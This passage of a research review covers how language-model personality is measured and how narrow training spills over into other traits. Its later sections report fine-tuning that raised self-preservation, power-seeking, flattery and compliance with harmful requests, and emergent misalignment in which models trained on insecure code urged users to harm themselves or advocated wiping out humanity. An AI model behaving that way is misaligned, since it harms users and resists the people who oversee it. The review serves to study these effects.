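$$x_{ij}=m+k_j(\theta_i-m)+b_i+\varepsilon_{ij}$$

where $m$ is the midpoint of the scale, $\theta_i$ is the respondent's trait level and $b_i$ is the response bias. The sign $k_j$ is +1 for ordinary items and −1 for reversed ones, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is whatever remains. On a five-point scale, a respondent with a trait level of 4 and no bias answers 4 to the item about worrying and 2 to the item about keeping cool. A respondent with an average trait level of 3 and a bias of +1 answers 4 to both.

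If respondents differ mostly in the trait, those with high average answers to the ordinary items will have low average answers to the reversed ones. If they differ mostly in bias, both averages will be high or low together. When $\rho$ is the correlation between the two averages, the bias accounts for this share of the variance in trait and bias combined:

$$\frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_\theta^2+\sigma_b^2}=\frac{1+\rho}{2}$$

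Meyer and colleagues gave 56 models a 300-item Big Five questionnaire that 20,993 people had already answered. For Neuroticism, $\rho$ was −.82 in people and +.68 in models. The bias therefore accounts for (1 − .82)/2 = 9% in people and (1 + .68)/2 = 84% in models. Across the five domains, its share ranged from 9% to 16% in people and from 81% to 90% in models.

This bias can make a scale look reliable. The researchers added 24 measures of risk-taking, including both questionnaires and choices between gambles. In the models' answers, scales with few or no reversed items had internal consistencies of .85 to .96, which psychologists would normally consider good to excellent. In scales with equal numbers of ordinary and reversed items, the average correlation between items was close to zero. Across all 29 measures, the average correlation between items tended to fall as the share of reversed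 items rose (r = −.95 in the models, −.41 in people). Changing the prompt, the order of the options or the method of extracting an answer made little difference.

More capable models had less bias. The ten commercial models had as much bias as the median person on Agreeableness and Conscientiousness, but about twice as much on Openness and Extraversion. Among the other 46 models, size made only a small, non-significant difference to bias.

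Some of what this method counts as bias may come from the content of the statements. If a model rejects both a statement about worry and one about calmness because it does not claim to have feelings, the formula gives it a negative bias. That would fit the component that Plisiecki and colleagues found. But content can't explain the whole result, because the pattern also appeared in the gambling tasks, where the model only chooses between options.

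The bias would be a serious problem for finding nuances by residualising. Like yes-saying in people, it cancels out of a balanced facet score but stays in the item residual. That residual would repeat and differ between models, so it would look like a nuance even though the bias affects every item. Researchers would have to estimate the bias from both positively and reverse-keyed items and remove it too.

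Meyer and colleagues' figure of 81% to 90% compares the bias only with the broad trait. It leaves out $\varepsilon_{ij}$, which includes everything specific to an item, so it doesn't show that models lack narrow tendencies. They ran the models at temperature zero, so this term contains no sampling noise and should be the same if the same prompt is repeated. It could reflect a nuance or just a reaction to one word in the statement, and the study doesn't separate the two.

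### Questionnaires compared with replies to users

Comparing a model's questionnaire answers with its behaviour is the closest substitute for a second rater. Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, made this comparison for eight models whose internal probabilities can be inspected. They used 104 questions that people had asked chatbots, online forums or an advice column, each with five possible replies. In earlier work, 681 people had filled in questionnaires and rated how similar the replies were to their own thinking. A reply counted as expressing a trait if people's ratings of it correlated at .30 or more with their scores for that trait.

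For each model, Song and colleagues computed the probability of every reply. They then averaged the log probabilities of the replies that expressed each trait, and ranked the traits by this score. They did the same for ten personal values, such as benevolence and power. The table shows how well the rankings agreed, averaged over the eight models.

| Rankings compared | Ten values | Big Five |
|---|---|---|
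| Long and short questionnaire | .74 | .77 |
| Long questionnaire and replies | .31 | .26 |
| Short questionnaire and replies | .28 | .11 |

The Big Five figures are imprecise because each correlation is based on only five traits. Correlations between the short questionnaire and the replies ranged from −.80 in one model to .90 in another. The overall gap is still large enough that it is unlikely to be due to chance.

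Models also answered questionnaire items for the same trait similarly. Knowing which of the Big Five an item belonged to explained 49% of the variance in a model's answers, compared with 9% expected by chance. It explained no more of the variance in the replies than expected by chance. Song and colleagues suspected that obvious trait words helped the models answer consistently, so they rewrote the items. For example, "is talkative" became "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say". This lowered the share of variance explained from 49% to 24%. In the values questionnaire, the share fell only from 53% to 43%, which was not statistically significant.

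People's answers did predict which replies they identified with, so the design does not rule out a link between questionnaires and replies. But the probability of a reply is an unusual measure of behaviour because it depends on every word, and a long reply is nearly always less probable than a short one. If each word lowers the natural logarithm of the probability by 1 on average, a 100-word reply scores −100 and a 50-word reply −50. A tendency that doubled the probability of a reply would add only 0.69. The difference between the rankings remained after a correction for length, but variation in topic and wording could still hide some consistency between single replies. The method also does not show what a model writes when it generates its own replies.

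The study also shows why personas are poor substitutes for people. When seven of the models took on personas of different ages, sexes, education levels and political views, their answers to the long values questionnaire shifted roughly as real people's answers differ between those groups. The average similarity was .60 (1 means shifts in the same direction, 0 means unrelated shifts). For the models' replies, the average similarity was −.03, so those shifts were almost unrelated to the differences between real groups.

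### Evidence for item-specific differences

The result closest to a nuance comes from a study of how models rate words. Kriegmair (2026), in *Machine individuality*, split each rating into four parts: how the models rate the word in general, the individual model's overall tendency to rate high or low, its particular response to that word, and a remainder that differs between repetitions. The models' particular responses to words accounted for 16.9% of the variance on average, well above what a statistical null model produced.

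This part is repeatable and separate from response bias, which makes it better evidence than high repeatability alone. But it is not equivalent to an item residual, because the analysis did not remove broader patterns. If one model rated all words about animals unusually high, each of those words would add to the 16.9%. In a personality questionnaire, the same calculation would combine domains, facets and nuances. Rating a word is also different from behaving in a certain way.

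None of these studies has shown valid item-specific variance in language models. They show that answers repeat and that models differ, but none removes the effects of broad traits and response bias from answers to single items and then compares what is left with behaviour. Song and colleagues compared answers with behaviour only for broad traits and values.

A suitable test would ask many models about the same narrow tendency in several wordings. If a model describes itself as more willing to change its mind than its broad traits and response bias would predict, it should also give up its answers more often than other models when users object. If this held across many conversations and models, the item would have measured a real, narrow tendency.

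### How an average hides a changed item

Even if every item were valid, a broad score could miss a large change in one of them. If the answer to item $j$ changes by $\Delta x_j$, the average over $n$ items changes by

$$\Delta \bar{x}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}k_j\,\Delta x_j$$

where $k_j$ is again −1 for reversed items. An answer that moves from 1 to 5 has changed as much as a five-point scale allows. In a 10-item scale, it raises the average by 4/10, or 0.4. In a 48-item scale, the length of a NEO domain, it raises the average by 4/48, or about 0.08.

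The small shift is also harder to distinguish from chance. Suppose a researcher gives a model the questionnaire five times before training and five times after, and its answers to each item vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.5.

| Measure | Change | Standard error of the change | Change divided by standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The single item | 4.00 | 0.32 | 12.6 |
| Average of 10 items | 0.40 | 0.10 | 4.0 |
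| Average of 48 items | 0.08 | 0.05 | 1.8 |

A result usually counts as significant when the last figure is about 2 or more. The change is clear in the item itself but is not significant in the 48-item average.

A scale's average can stay the same when its items change in opposite directions, for example if one item moves from 1 to 5 and another, worded in the same direction, moves from 5 to 1. If a scale has five ordinary and five reversed items, a change in response bias could raise all ten answers by one point without changing the score. An unchanged broad score therefore does not show that behaviour is unchanged. Researchers who train a model need to compare its answers item by item and measure the relevant behaviour directly.

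A model's average score can also change because it stops answering an item, even if its other answers stay the same. Shao and colleagues, for example, calculated each score from only the items that a model had answered. If a model answers 4 to nine items and 1 to the tenth, its average is 3.7. If it stops answering the tenth item after training, the average rises to 4.0.

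## Experiments that change one trait in a language model and measure the others

In several recent experiments, researchers have tested how changing one trait in a language model affects its other traits. They push a model towards one kind of behaviour, test it for many others, and compare the results with those of the unchanged model.

### Raising one propensity at a time

A *propensity* is a language model's measurable tendency to behave in a certain way, such as flattering the user. *Spillover* is the change in one propensity when researchers deliberately change another. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, measured spillover between 24 propensities. Some, including agreeableness and neuroticism, are as broad as a Big Five domain. Others are narrower, such as caring about animals, claiming to be sentient and complying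 with requests to harm someone.

They used three models. Qwen3.5-9B is an ordinary chatbot model, and Qwen3.5-9B-Base is its *base model*, the version from before the training that turned it into a chatbot. The third, Nemotron-3-Super-120B, is a larger chatbot model from a different family. The researchers raised each propensity in up to four ways:

- **System prompt:** an instruction at the start of the conversation tells the model to behave that way.
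- **Examples in the prompt:** the model sees eight sample answers that show the behaviour.
- **Fine-tuning:** the researchers train the model further on 50 such answers.
- **Reward:** the model answers practice questions, another AI model scores the answers for the propensity, and training reinforces the high-scoring ones.

Prompts leave the model unchanged, while fine-tuning and reward alter it. Not every method suited every model, which left ten combinations of model and method, or 240 runs for the 24 propensities. Hunter and colleagues excluded 24 runs in which the target propensity hardly moved. Fine-tuning failed to raise agreeableness or care for the user in either chatbot model, perhaps because both traits were already high. The researchers also lowered seven propensities by fine-tuning, which brought the total to 237 successful runs.

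After each run, the model answered at least 100 test questions for each of the 24 propensities. A judge model, GPT-5.6-luna, discarded answers that gave no evidence about the propensity and scored the rest from 0 to 100. To isolate each propensity, Hunter and colleagues had scored every sample answer on all the other propensities and replaced questions whose answers also differed on a propensity other than the intended one.

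### The spillover formula

If method $E$ raises propensity $A$ in model $M$, the spillover onto propensity $B$ is $B$'s score afterwards minus its score in the unchanged model:

$$S_{M,E}(A\to B)=z_B(M\text{ after }E\text{ raises }A)-z_B(M)$$

The score $z_B$ is an average over the $n_B$ test questions for $B$:

$$z_B=\frac{1}{\sigma_B}\cdot\frac{1}{n_B}\sum_{p=1}^{n_B}\ln\frac{q_p}{1-q_p}\qquad\text{with}\qquad q_p=\frac{s_p+0.5}{101}$$

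Here $s_p$ is the judge's score for question $p$. The logarithm stretches the ends of the scale, and $\sigma_B$ is the standard deviation of the stretched scores across questions and all versions of the model that the same method produced. If the average stretched score rises from −1.0 to 0.25 and $\sigma_B$ is 2.5, the spillover is 1.25/2.5 = +0.5.

Stretching makes the same change in the judge's score count for more near the ends of the scale. A rise from 50 to 60 adds 0.40 before the division by $\sigma_B$, while a rise from 90 to 100 adds 3.15. A rise from 0 to 5 adds 2.45, more than a rise from 50 to 90. A large spillover can therefore mean that a behaviour the model almost never showed has become slightly less rare.

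### How much the other propensities moved

For each run, Hunter and colleagues averaged the absolute spillover across the other 23 propensities and divided it by the change in the target. The median ratio was 0.27, so when a target rose by 2 units, the others typically moved by about half a unit each. The ratio stayed between 0.20 and 0.31 for each method, both kinds of model and both directions of change. Stronger pushes produced more spillover (rank correlation .45).

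The target propensity moved far more than the others, but the others also moved. The ratio exaggerates how much the propensities depend on each other, because it ignores signs and so counts random error as movement. For example, a propensity that changes by +0.2 or −0.2 by chance counts as 0.2 either way. Some of the movement also happens whichever propensity is the target.

The researchers tried to predict spillover to find out where it comes from. The table shows how well different predictions ranked the effects of fine-tuning.

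| Forecast of fine-tuning spillover from A to B | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Same fine-tuning in the other two models | .71 |
| Average effect on B of fine-tuning other propensities | .58 |
| System prompt for A in the same model | .58 |
| Reward for A in the same model | .42 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, with its best instructions | .35 |
| Effect on B of fine-tuning on neutral answers | .34 |
| Human trait correlations | .32 |
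| The model's own forecast | .24 |
| Effect on A of fine-tuning B | .18 |

The .71 could arise because different models organise traits in the same way, or because all three models trained on the same 50 answers per propensity. Every answer shows more than one trait. An answer written to show confidence may also sound brusque, and every model that trains on it will then become more confident and more brusque. Hunter and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the models' contribution from that of the examples. New examples by a different writer would help to separate them, much as a second rater does in studies of people.

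The .32 correlation for the forecast from human correlations also partly reflects Claude's judgement. The researchers gave Claude a list of findings about people, such as the negative correlation between honesty-humility and narcissism, which covered 27 of the 276 possible pairs. Claude then filled in the whole table by giving each propensity loadings on six human factors. On the pairs with the strongest human evidence, the forecast's correlation rose to .41.

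Hunter and colleagues say that .32 is roughly half the predictable signal, because the models' results correlate with each other at only .69. The share is smaller when measured as variance. If the .69 comes entirely from what two models have in common, a perfect forecast of that common part would correlate with each model at √.69, or .83. The human forecast's correlation of .32 is .39 of that maximum (.32/.83), which corresponds to 15% of the common variance.

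### Drift under neutral training

The second row of the table gives the prediction that each propensity changes by its usual amount, whatever the researchers are trying to raise. Hunter and colleagues call this usual change *drift*, and it predicts spillover much better than human psychology does.

They also trained three copies of each model on answers designed to show no particular propensity. In Qwen3.5-9B, this neutral training moved propensities about half as much as typical spillover did, and several drifted more.

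| Change in Qwen3.5-9B | Neutral training | Drift |
|---|---|---|
| Claiming to be sentient | +0.15 | +0.72 |
| Complying with harmful requests | +0.15 | +0.56 |
| Caring about the user | −0.34 | −0.99 |

A likely explanation is that further training partly undoes the training that made the model a chatbot. Across the 24 propensities, Qwen3.5-9B's drift correlated at .88 with the difference between it and its base model. Some of that correlation could come from scores generally moving towards the middle of the scale, but it was still .72 after the researchers controlled for each propensity's starting level.

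Which model writes the training answers also matters. In an earlier version of the experiment, Hunter and colleagues trained a Llama model on untargeted answers by three other models. In each case, it became more like the model that wrote the answers, strongly for Qwen3-8B (r = .90) and weakly for a Nemotron model (r = .38, no better than chance). Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote most of the sample answers in the main experiment, so some of the spillover may be a shift towards Claude's style.

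Even training on ordinary text may change a model's apparent personality. Wang, Zhuang and Liu (2026) trained copies of Llama-3-8B on legal, biomedical, literary and other documents, without targeting any trait, and report in *Experiences Build Characters* that the copies had distinct Big Five profiles. But they measured the profiles with a questionnaire, so shifts in response bias could account for some of the differences.

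### Training on cooperation and other surprising cases

Some harmless targets raised worrying propensities in all three models. The figures are averages over the three.

| Fine-tuning target | Propensity that rose | Spillover |
|---|---|---|
| Claiming to be sentient | Self-preservation | +1.10 |
| Cooperation | Complying with harmful requests | +0.84 |
| Risk-taking | Complying with harmful requests | +0.65 |
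| Cooperation | Punitiveness | +0.62 |
| Rule-based ethics | Self-preservation | +0.57 |
| Virtue ethics | Spitefulness | +0.56 |

Training on cooperation also lowered agreeableness and care for the user, by 0.52 each. Cooperative people tend to be kinder, so the forecast based on human traits was the opposite in all four cases.

Part of the effect of cooperation training is probably general drift from fine-tuning. Fine-tuning Qwen3.5-9B on other propensities raised its compliance with harmful requests by 0.56 on average, two thirds of the effect of cooperation training, and lowered its care for the user by 0.99, almost twice as much as cooperation training did. The comparison is rough because the cooperation figures also include the other two models, but it suggests that cooperation training has little effect on care for the user beyond drift and a modest one on compliance. The +1.10 for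 self-preservation is harder to explain as drift because it is the largest effect of its kind.

Spillover between traits was often one-sided. Training on honesty and humility lowered narcissism by 0.59, while training on narcissism left honesty and humility almost unchanged (−0.08). Training on spitefulness raised compliance with harmful requests by 1.2 and power-seeking by 0.43, but training on power-seeking raised spitefulness by only 0.12. Human correlations could not predict this difference because a correlation has no direction. The difference also counts against a simple common-cause account, in which raising narcissism by strengthening a shared cause should also lower honesty and humility.

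### Three factors and the half they leave out

Hunter and colleagues then treated each changed version of a model as if it were a person and ran a factor analysis, the method psychologists used to find the Big Five. The analysis covered 73 to 89 versions of each model and the 19 propensities that resemble human traits. They first subtracted the average spillover for each method, which removes most of the drift.

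Three factors accounted for about half the variance. The first combines narcissism, claims of superintelligence, risk-taking, power-seeking and flattery. The second combines agreeableness and care for users and animals, with punitiveness at the opposite end. The third combines honesty-humility, cooperation and rule-based ethics. All three appeared in each model, and their loadings were far more similar across models than in randomly shuffled data.

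The propensities differ greatly in how closely they follow these factors. The last column is the squared loading.

| Propensity | Loading on its main factor | Share explained |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty-humility | .92 | 85% |
| Agreeableness | .88 | 77% |
| Narcissism | .86 | 74% |
| Claiming to be sentient | .54 | 29% |
| Spitefulness | −.44 | 19% |
| Self-preservation | −.07 | under 1% |

Self-preservation changes almost independently of the broad factors, but this does not establish that it is a model's version of a nuance. The change that the factors leave unexplained, like an item residual, contains both specific change and random error. In people, a second questionnaire separates the two. In a model, separating them would take a second training run with a different *seed*, the number that sets the random choices made during training, but Hunter and colleagues ran each combination only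 once.

Repeating every run would help separate specific change from error. If the factors leave 50% of the variance unexplained, and the unexplained parts correlate at .60 between the two sets of runs, then 30% of the total variance is repeatable specific change and 20% is error. If they correlate at .10, only 5% is specific change. The published data are compatible with either result.

These propensities also differ from single questionnaire items, because each score averages at least 100 questions. Even a repeatable change in self-preservation could therefore be a change in a whole trait that the three factors miss. The AI judge could also make propensities appear to move together if it gives friendly-sounding answers high marks on several of them at once. A second AI judge agreed closely with the first (.92), but it could share this bias, and the researchers compared the scores with human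 ratings only in spot checks.

### Steering a model's internal activations

Training examples always show several traits, so some researchers skip them and change a model's internal state directly. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers called *activations*. Researchers *steer* the model by adding a fixed list of numbers, a vector, to the activations of one layer while the model writes:

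$$h\leftarrow h+\alpha v$$

Here $h$ stands for the activations, $v$ is the vector for a trait and $\alpha$ is the strength of the push.

Blas, Jia and Ferrara (2026), in *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models*, made such vectors for the Big Five. For each trait, they generated 500 short statements written as if by someone high in the trait and 500 as if by someone low in it. The vector is half the difference between the model's average activations for the two sets. They steered 13 models at ten strengths, from zero to the most effective, and scored the models' short answers about everyday situations on all five traits.

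In 96% of cases, the target trait rose or fell with $\alpha$ in a roughly straight line, which explained at least 75% of the variance. The other four traits often moved too, but only 56% of their trends met that threshold.

Blas and colleagues compared these movements with the *Big Two*, a model of human personality that groups agreeableness, conscientiousness and low neuroticism into stability, and extraversion and openness into plasticity. Traits in the same group should move together. The researchers tested four trait pairs in each language model and counted a pair as a match only if all the correlations had the predicted sign, whichever trait they steered and in whichever direction.

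| Pair of traits | Predicted relation | Models that matched (of 13) |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness and conscientiousness | Same direction | 10 |
| Neuroticism and agreeableness | Opposite | 9 |
| Extraversion and openness | Same direction | 4 |
| Neuroticism and conscientiousness | Opposite | 1 |

The total is 24 matches out of 52, or 46%. Whether this is low depends on how many matches chance would produce. A match needs four correct signs, so 6% of cases would match if the signs were independent coin tosses, and 50% would if all four always agreed with each other. The differences between the trait pairs are more informative than the total. For example, neuroticism and conscientiousness are negatively related in people, but almost no model reproduced this under steering.

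The study also reports a *leakage* score, for example 0.4 for Qwen3-8B and 0.7 for Qwen3-1.7B. This score is not comparable to the 0.27 in Hunter and colleagues' experiment because it averages correlations, which measure how consistently another trait moves with the steered one, not how far it moves. If steering raises extraversion from 3.0 to 5.0 and openness from only 3.0 to 3.1, both in equal steps, their correlation is still 1.

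Vectors do not isolate a trait perfectly either, because the statements used to build them can express more than one trait. Someone who describes herself as organised may also sound calm. The text classifiers that scored the answers were trained on the same statements, so any overlap in wording between traits could appear as leakage.

Other steering studies give more support to a human-like trait structure, or leave the question open. *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026) reports that steering towards agreeableness helped with anger management and ethics but slightly weakened self-assertion, and that steering towards openness improved creativity but worsened the management of responsibilities. It compares these side effects with findings about people in similar tasks. Agreement with those findings is compatible with the mismatches above, since a trait can affect a task in the expected way without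 moving the other traits as it does in people. *Mechanistic Personality Analysis of LLMs* (2026) tunes single traits and leaves the effects on other traits to future work.

A steering vector for a whole domain also cannot reveal much about nuances. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) points out that such vectors average over very different items, and that a model may represent a trait with several directions instead of one. A vector made from statements about a single item would work better, but these studies steer whole domains.

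### One behaviour across different topics

A nuance of anxiety, such as fear of heights, can be narrow because it appears only in certain situations. The equivalent in a language model would be a tendency that appears only on certain topics. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) tested whether training can confine a behaviour to certain topics. They fine-tuned five models to give unsafe advice about medicine or extreme sports, or to flatter users who asked about law or medicine, then measured the same behaviour on other topics.

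The rates on two topics followed a simple relationship:

$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{new}})=a+\beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{trained}})$$

Here $p$ is the share of answers that show the behaviour, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1. The slope $\beta$ measures how strongly the behaviour carries over. With $a$ = −1 and $\beta$ = .6, a model that gives unsafe advice in 50% of medical answers would do so in 16% of answers on the new topic, and one that gives it in 84% of medical answers would do so in 34%.

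For each pair of topics, one line fitted all five models well. Mukherjee and colleagues then predicted each model's rates from a line fitted to the other four. These predictions explained a median of 94% of the variance for flattery and 67% for unsafe advice. Training for longer or with a different learning rate mostly moved models along the line, so these changes reduced unsafe advice on new topics mainly by also reducing it on the trained topic.

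Training only the last three layers produced a lower slope for unsafe advice than training the first three in all ten pairs of topics, so a model could learn to give unsafe advice on one topic while giving less of it on others. The choice of layers made no difference for flattery, which was about as common on new topics as on the trained topic.

How narrow a change stays therefore depends on the behaviour and on which part of the model is trained. Unsafe medical advice can stay partly confined to medicine, while flattery seems to spread to every topic tested. The study tracked only one behaviour at a time, so it does not show whether the models' other traits changed.

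### The persona selection model

One theory offers a reason why changes spread at all. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, argue that a chatbot is best understood as a character that a language model portrays. The formal version of *the persona selection model* has four parts:

1. While learning to predict text, a language model learns to portray many characters, or *personas*, including real people, fictional characters and AI systems.
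2. Later training can be viewed as evidence about which of these the chatbot, called the Assistant, is. Characters likely to give the training answers gain weight and the others lose it.
3. The result is still a range of possible characters, so the wording of a conversation can shift which one appears.
4. The Assistant's character largely determines how the chatbot behaves.

The second part works like Bayes' rule. If $k$ is a possible character and the training data consist of questions $x_i$ with answers $y_i$, then

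$$P(k\mid\text{data})\propto P(k)\prod_i P(y_i\mid x_i,k)$$

Suppose considerate characters have 90% of the weight and pushovers, who go along with whatever others want, have 10%. In one training example, the Assistant agrees to a group's plan. A considerate character would do this with probability .5 and a pushover with probability .9. The pushovers' share rises to .09/(.09 + .45), or 17%, after one such example, 68% after five and 98% after ten. Pushovers also do what harmful users ask, so this shift could explain why training on cooperation made models more compliant.

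However, this explanation could also have fit the opposite result. If the models had become less compliant, one could have said that cooperative characters are usually considerate. Testing the theory requires using it to predict results in advance. Hunter and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5.5 to forecast spillover under eight theories, including this one, and without any theory. All the forecasts correlated with the results at about .21 to .35, and no theory clearly improved on the forecasts made without one.

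Other results in the study support the general idea. System prompts and fine-tuning had similar side effects (.58), as one would expect if both select a character from the same range. System prompts also had very similar side effects in the two chatbot models (.83), as one would expect if models trained on much the same human writing learn much the same characters. The resemblance to human traits, though weak, also supports the idea.

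The differences between methods are harder for the theory to explain. Fine-tuning for a propensity and rewarding the same propensity produced side effects that correlated at only .42. In Qwen3.5-9B, the side effects of fine-tuning and of examples in the prompt correlated at .16, compared with .67 in its base model. Hunter and colleagues conclude that the theory points in the right direction but is far from complete.

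A defender of Marks and colleagues' theory could answer that each method supplies different evidence. Fine-tuning uses answers that Claude wrote, while reward reinforces the model's own answers, and the two sets of answers may suggest different characters even when both are cooperative. Eight examples in a prompt may also be too weak to shift a chatbot model, where they failed for six of the 24 propensities. Marks and colleagues leave open how complete the theory is, and they do not claim that the Assistant is a single character that stays the same in every context.

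The theory allows for narrow change, because characters can have isolated habits. It implies that a change spreads further when the trained behaviour reveals more about a character. Many otherwise different people plan their trips in detail, so training a model on that habit should leave most of its other traits unchanged. Cruelty to animals reveals much more about a character, so training on it should change many traits. Researchers could test this prediction with behaviours as narrow as a single questionnaire item.

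### How to test a single item

None of the studies above trains one item-sized behaviour and then measures the rest of its trait. A suitable experiment could use planning trips in detail, which belongs to Conscientiousness, and would need the following steps:

1. Divide Conscientiousness into about 20 narrow behaviours and write many test questions for each, in different wordings and settings.
2. Write training answers that show detailed trip planning but are average on the other 19 behaviours. Have several judges check this.
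3. Write neutral answers to the same questions, by the same writer and of the same length, without the detailed planning.
4. Fine-tune many copies of a model on each set, with a different seed for every copy.
5. Score trip planning, the other 19 behaviours and the remaining Big Five domains. Leave trip planning out of the Conscientiousness score.
6. Repeat the experiment with answers by a different writer, and then with other behaviours and models.

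Leaving trip planning out of the Conscientiousness score keeps its own rise from looking like a small change in the whole trait.

Comparing the trained model with neutral copies controls for drift. If the other 19 behaviours fall by 0.3 after training on trip planning and by 0.3 after neutral training, the trip-planning training had no effect on them, although comparing only before and after would suggest one.

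| Other behaviours, compared with neutral copies | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| No change | Trip planning changed on its own |
| Only closely related ones rise, such as keeping lists | A facet changed, or neighbouring behaviours influence each other |
| All rise in proportion to their loadings | Conscientiousness as a whole changed |
| Behaviours from many domains change | The training answers showed more than trip planning, or the model adopted a different character |

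Researchers need repeated runs, and they need more of them to show that nothing else changed than to show that something did. Suppose the score for the other 19 behaviours has a standard deviation of 0.3 across seeds. With 10 copies of the model in each group, researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting a spillover of 0.38. If there were in fact no spillover, they would need about 39 copies in each group to have an 80% chance of showing that any spillover is smaller than 0.2, and about 154 to show that it is smaller than 0.1.

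Researchers could also run the reverse experiment, training a model on the other 19 behaviours and checking whether trip planning rises too. If it rises about as much as its loading predicts, trip planning is part of Conscientiousness in that model. If it stays at the level seen in the neutral copies, a broad trait can change without changing one of its narrow behaviours.

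## Experiments in which narrow training changes broad behaviour

Much of the evidence on how far the effects of narrow training spread concerns harmful behaviours, not ordinary ones such as planning trips. A chatbot fine-tuned on one kind of bad example sometimes starts to behave badly on unrelated subjects. Jan Betley and his co-workers discovered this effect and named it *emergent misalignment*. They first posted their results in 2025, and *Nature* published them in January 2026 as *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*.

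### Insecure code and its controls

Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant supplies code with a security flaw and doesn't mention it. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) show one of these examples in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. The code should accept only a company's own web addresses, but its loose check also accepts look-alikes.

The fine-tuned model then answered questions that had nothing to do with programming. In some of its answers, it told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and advocated wiping out humanity (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*).

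To count such answers, the researchers had a second model rate every answer from 0 to 100, once for alignment with human values and once for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 on alignment and at least 50 on coherence, a threshold that excludes gibberish. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that in the original work, 20% of answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, but only 6% of answers to 48 questions that the researchers had registered in advance. The well-known 20% figure therefore depends partly on which questions the researchers selected.

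The most informative control used nearly identical flawed code but changed the apparent reason for writing it, presenting it as material for a security course. Training on this version mostly did not produce broad misalignment, so the flaws alone cannot explain the effect.

In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) repeated the experiment in four model families, with secure code as the control. Each version of a model answered the eight questions 30 times. The table shows average alignment scores.

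| Model | Before fine-tuning | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

These scores are averages, not shares of harmful answers. If harmful answers scored 10 and all others 95, an average of 67.7 would mean that about a third were harmful. Fine-tuning on secure code also lowered the two Qwen models' scores, by 11 and 5 points, so part of their decline comes from fine-tuning itself.

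Training on insecure code does not always cause more misalignment than training on the educational version, which presents the code as part of a security course. Nadaf trained copies of a smaller model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, on the two original datasets and collected 400 answers from each copy. The rate of misaligned answers was 1.8% to 5.2% after training on insecure code and, if anything, higher after training on the educational version, at 4.5% to 8.0%.

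### Why a narrow lesson might spread

One explanation, offered by theories such as the persona selection model, is that training examples are evidence about their author. Suppose a helpful character slips an unmentioned flaw into its code 5% of the time and a malicious one does so 50% of the time. Each flawed example then multiplies the odds in favour of the malicious character by ten. If the user has asked for flawed code for a course, both characters supply it equally often and the odds stay the same, which would explain why the educational version is mostly harmless.

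Another explanation is that fine-tuning changes numbers inside the model that affect many behaviours, so an adjustment that helps the model write insecure code may also disturb how it talks about other things. Nadaf calls this the *accumulation* account, and calls the explanation in which the model infers something about the author the *inference* account.

They disagree about whether the narrow lesson and the broad effect are already linked before training. To test this, Nadaf computed the first update each dataset would make to the model before training, and measured how far it would push the model towards misaligned answers to unrelated questions. Insecure code pushed the model further than its educational version on 69% of 75 groups of questions. But the difference was only about 7% of the push they shared, and ordinary chat data pushed further than insecure code. The result supports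 the inference account for a small part of the effect and leaves the larger part unexplained.

Li and colleagues propose a third explanation, in which what a model learns in fine-tuning spreads to questions that resemble the training data. They took 822 real user prompts that a model could answer in a harmful way. Before fine-tuning, they recorded the model's activations for each prompt and measured how far these were from the average activations for the training prompts. After fine-tuning, they scored how "evil" the model's answers were.

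Prompts further from the training data produced answers that were less evil. The rank correlation between distance and how evil the answers were averaged −.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −.07 before fine-tuning. These figures overstate how well distance predicts a single answer, because the researchers averaged the scores within groups of up to 20 prompts and reported each model's layer with the strongest correlation. The relationship does appear in many layers, though.

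Li and colleagues use this result to argue against the idea that the model adopts a generally evil character. When they instead told four models to act evil, the correlation between distance and evil answers averaged only −.08. But it ranged from −.66 in one model to +.69 in another, so prompting does not produce one typical pattern for comparison. A character could also behave worse in some situations than in others, as people do, so the distance results are evidence against a character that is equally evil everywhere, but not against the inference account as a whole.

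### Why the broad solution is easier to learn

A model trained on bad medical advice can fit the examples in at least two ways. It can learn to give bad advice in general, or only about medicine. The narrower solution requires the model to limit its bad advice to medicine, but the examples never show that limit because they contain no good advice on other subjects.

Soligo, Turner and colleagues compared the broad and narrow solutions in *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard* (2026). *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that Soligo's team found the broad solution much easier to reach, as measured by efficiency and stability. A solution is efficient if it fits the examples well with a small change to the model, and stable if it still fits them well after small disturbances to the model. Ordinary training optimises only for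 a good fit, so it tends to find the solution that needs less change.

Zhang and colleagues also refer to Soligo and colleagues' findings on *KL regularisation*, a method that can favour a narrow solution. It adds a penalty for moving away from the original model. In one common form, training minimises

$$L_{\text{topic}}(\theta)+\lambda\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{y}p_0(y\mid x_i)\ln\frac{p_0(y\mid x_i)}{p_\theta(y\mid x_i)}$$

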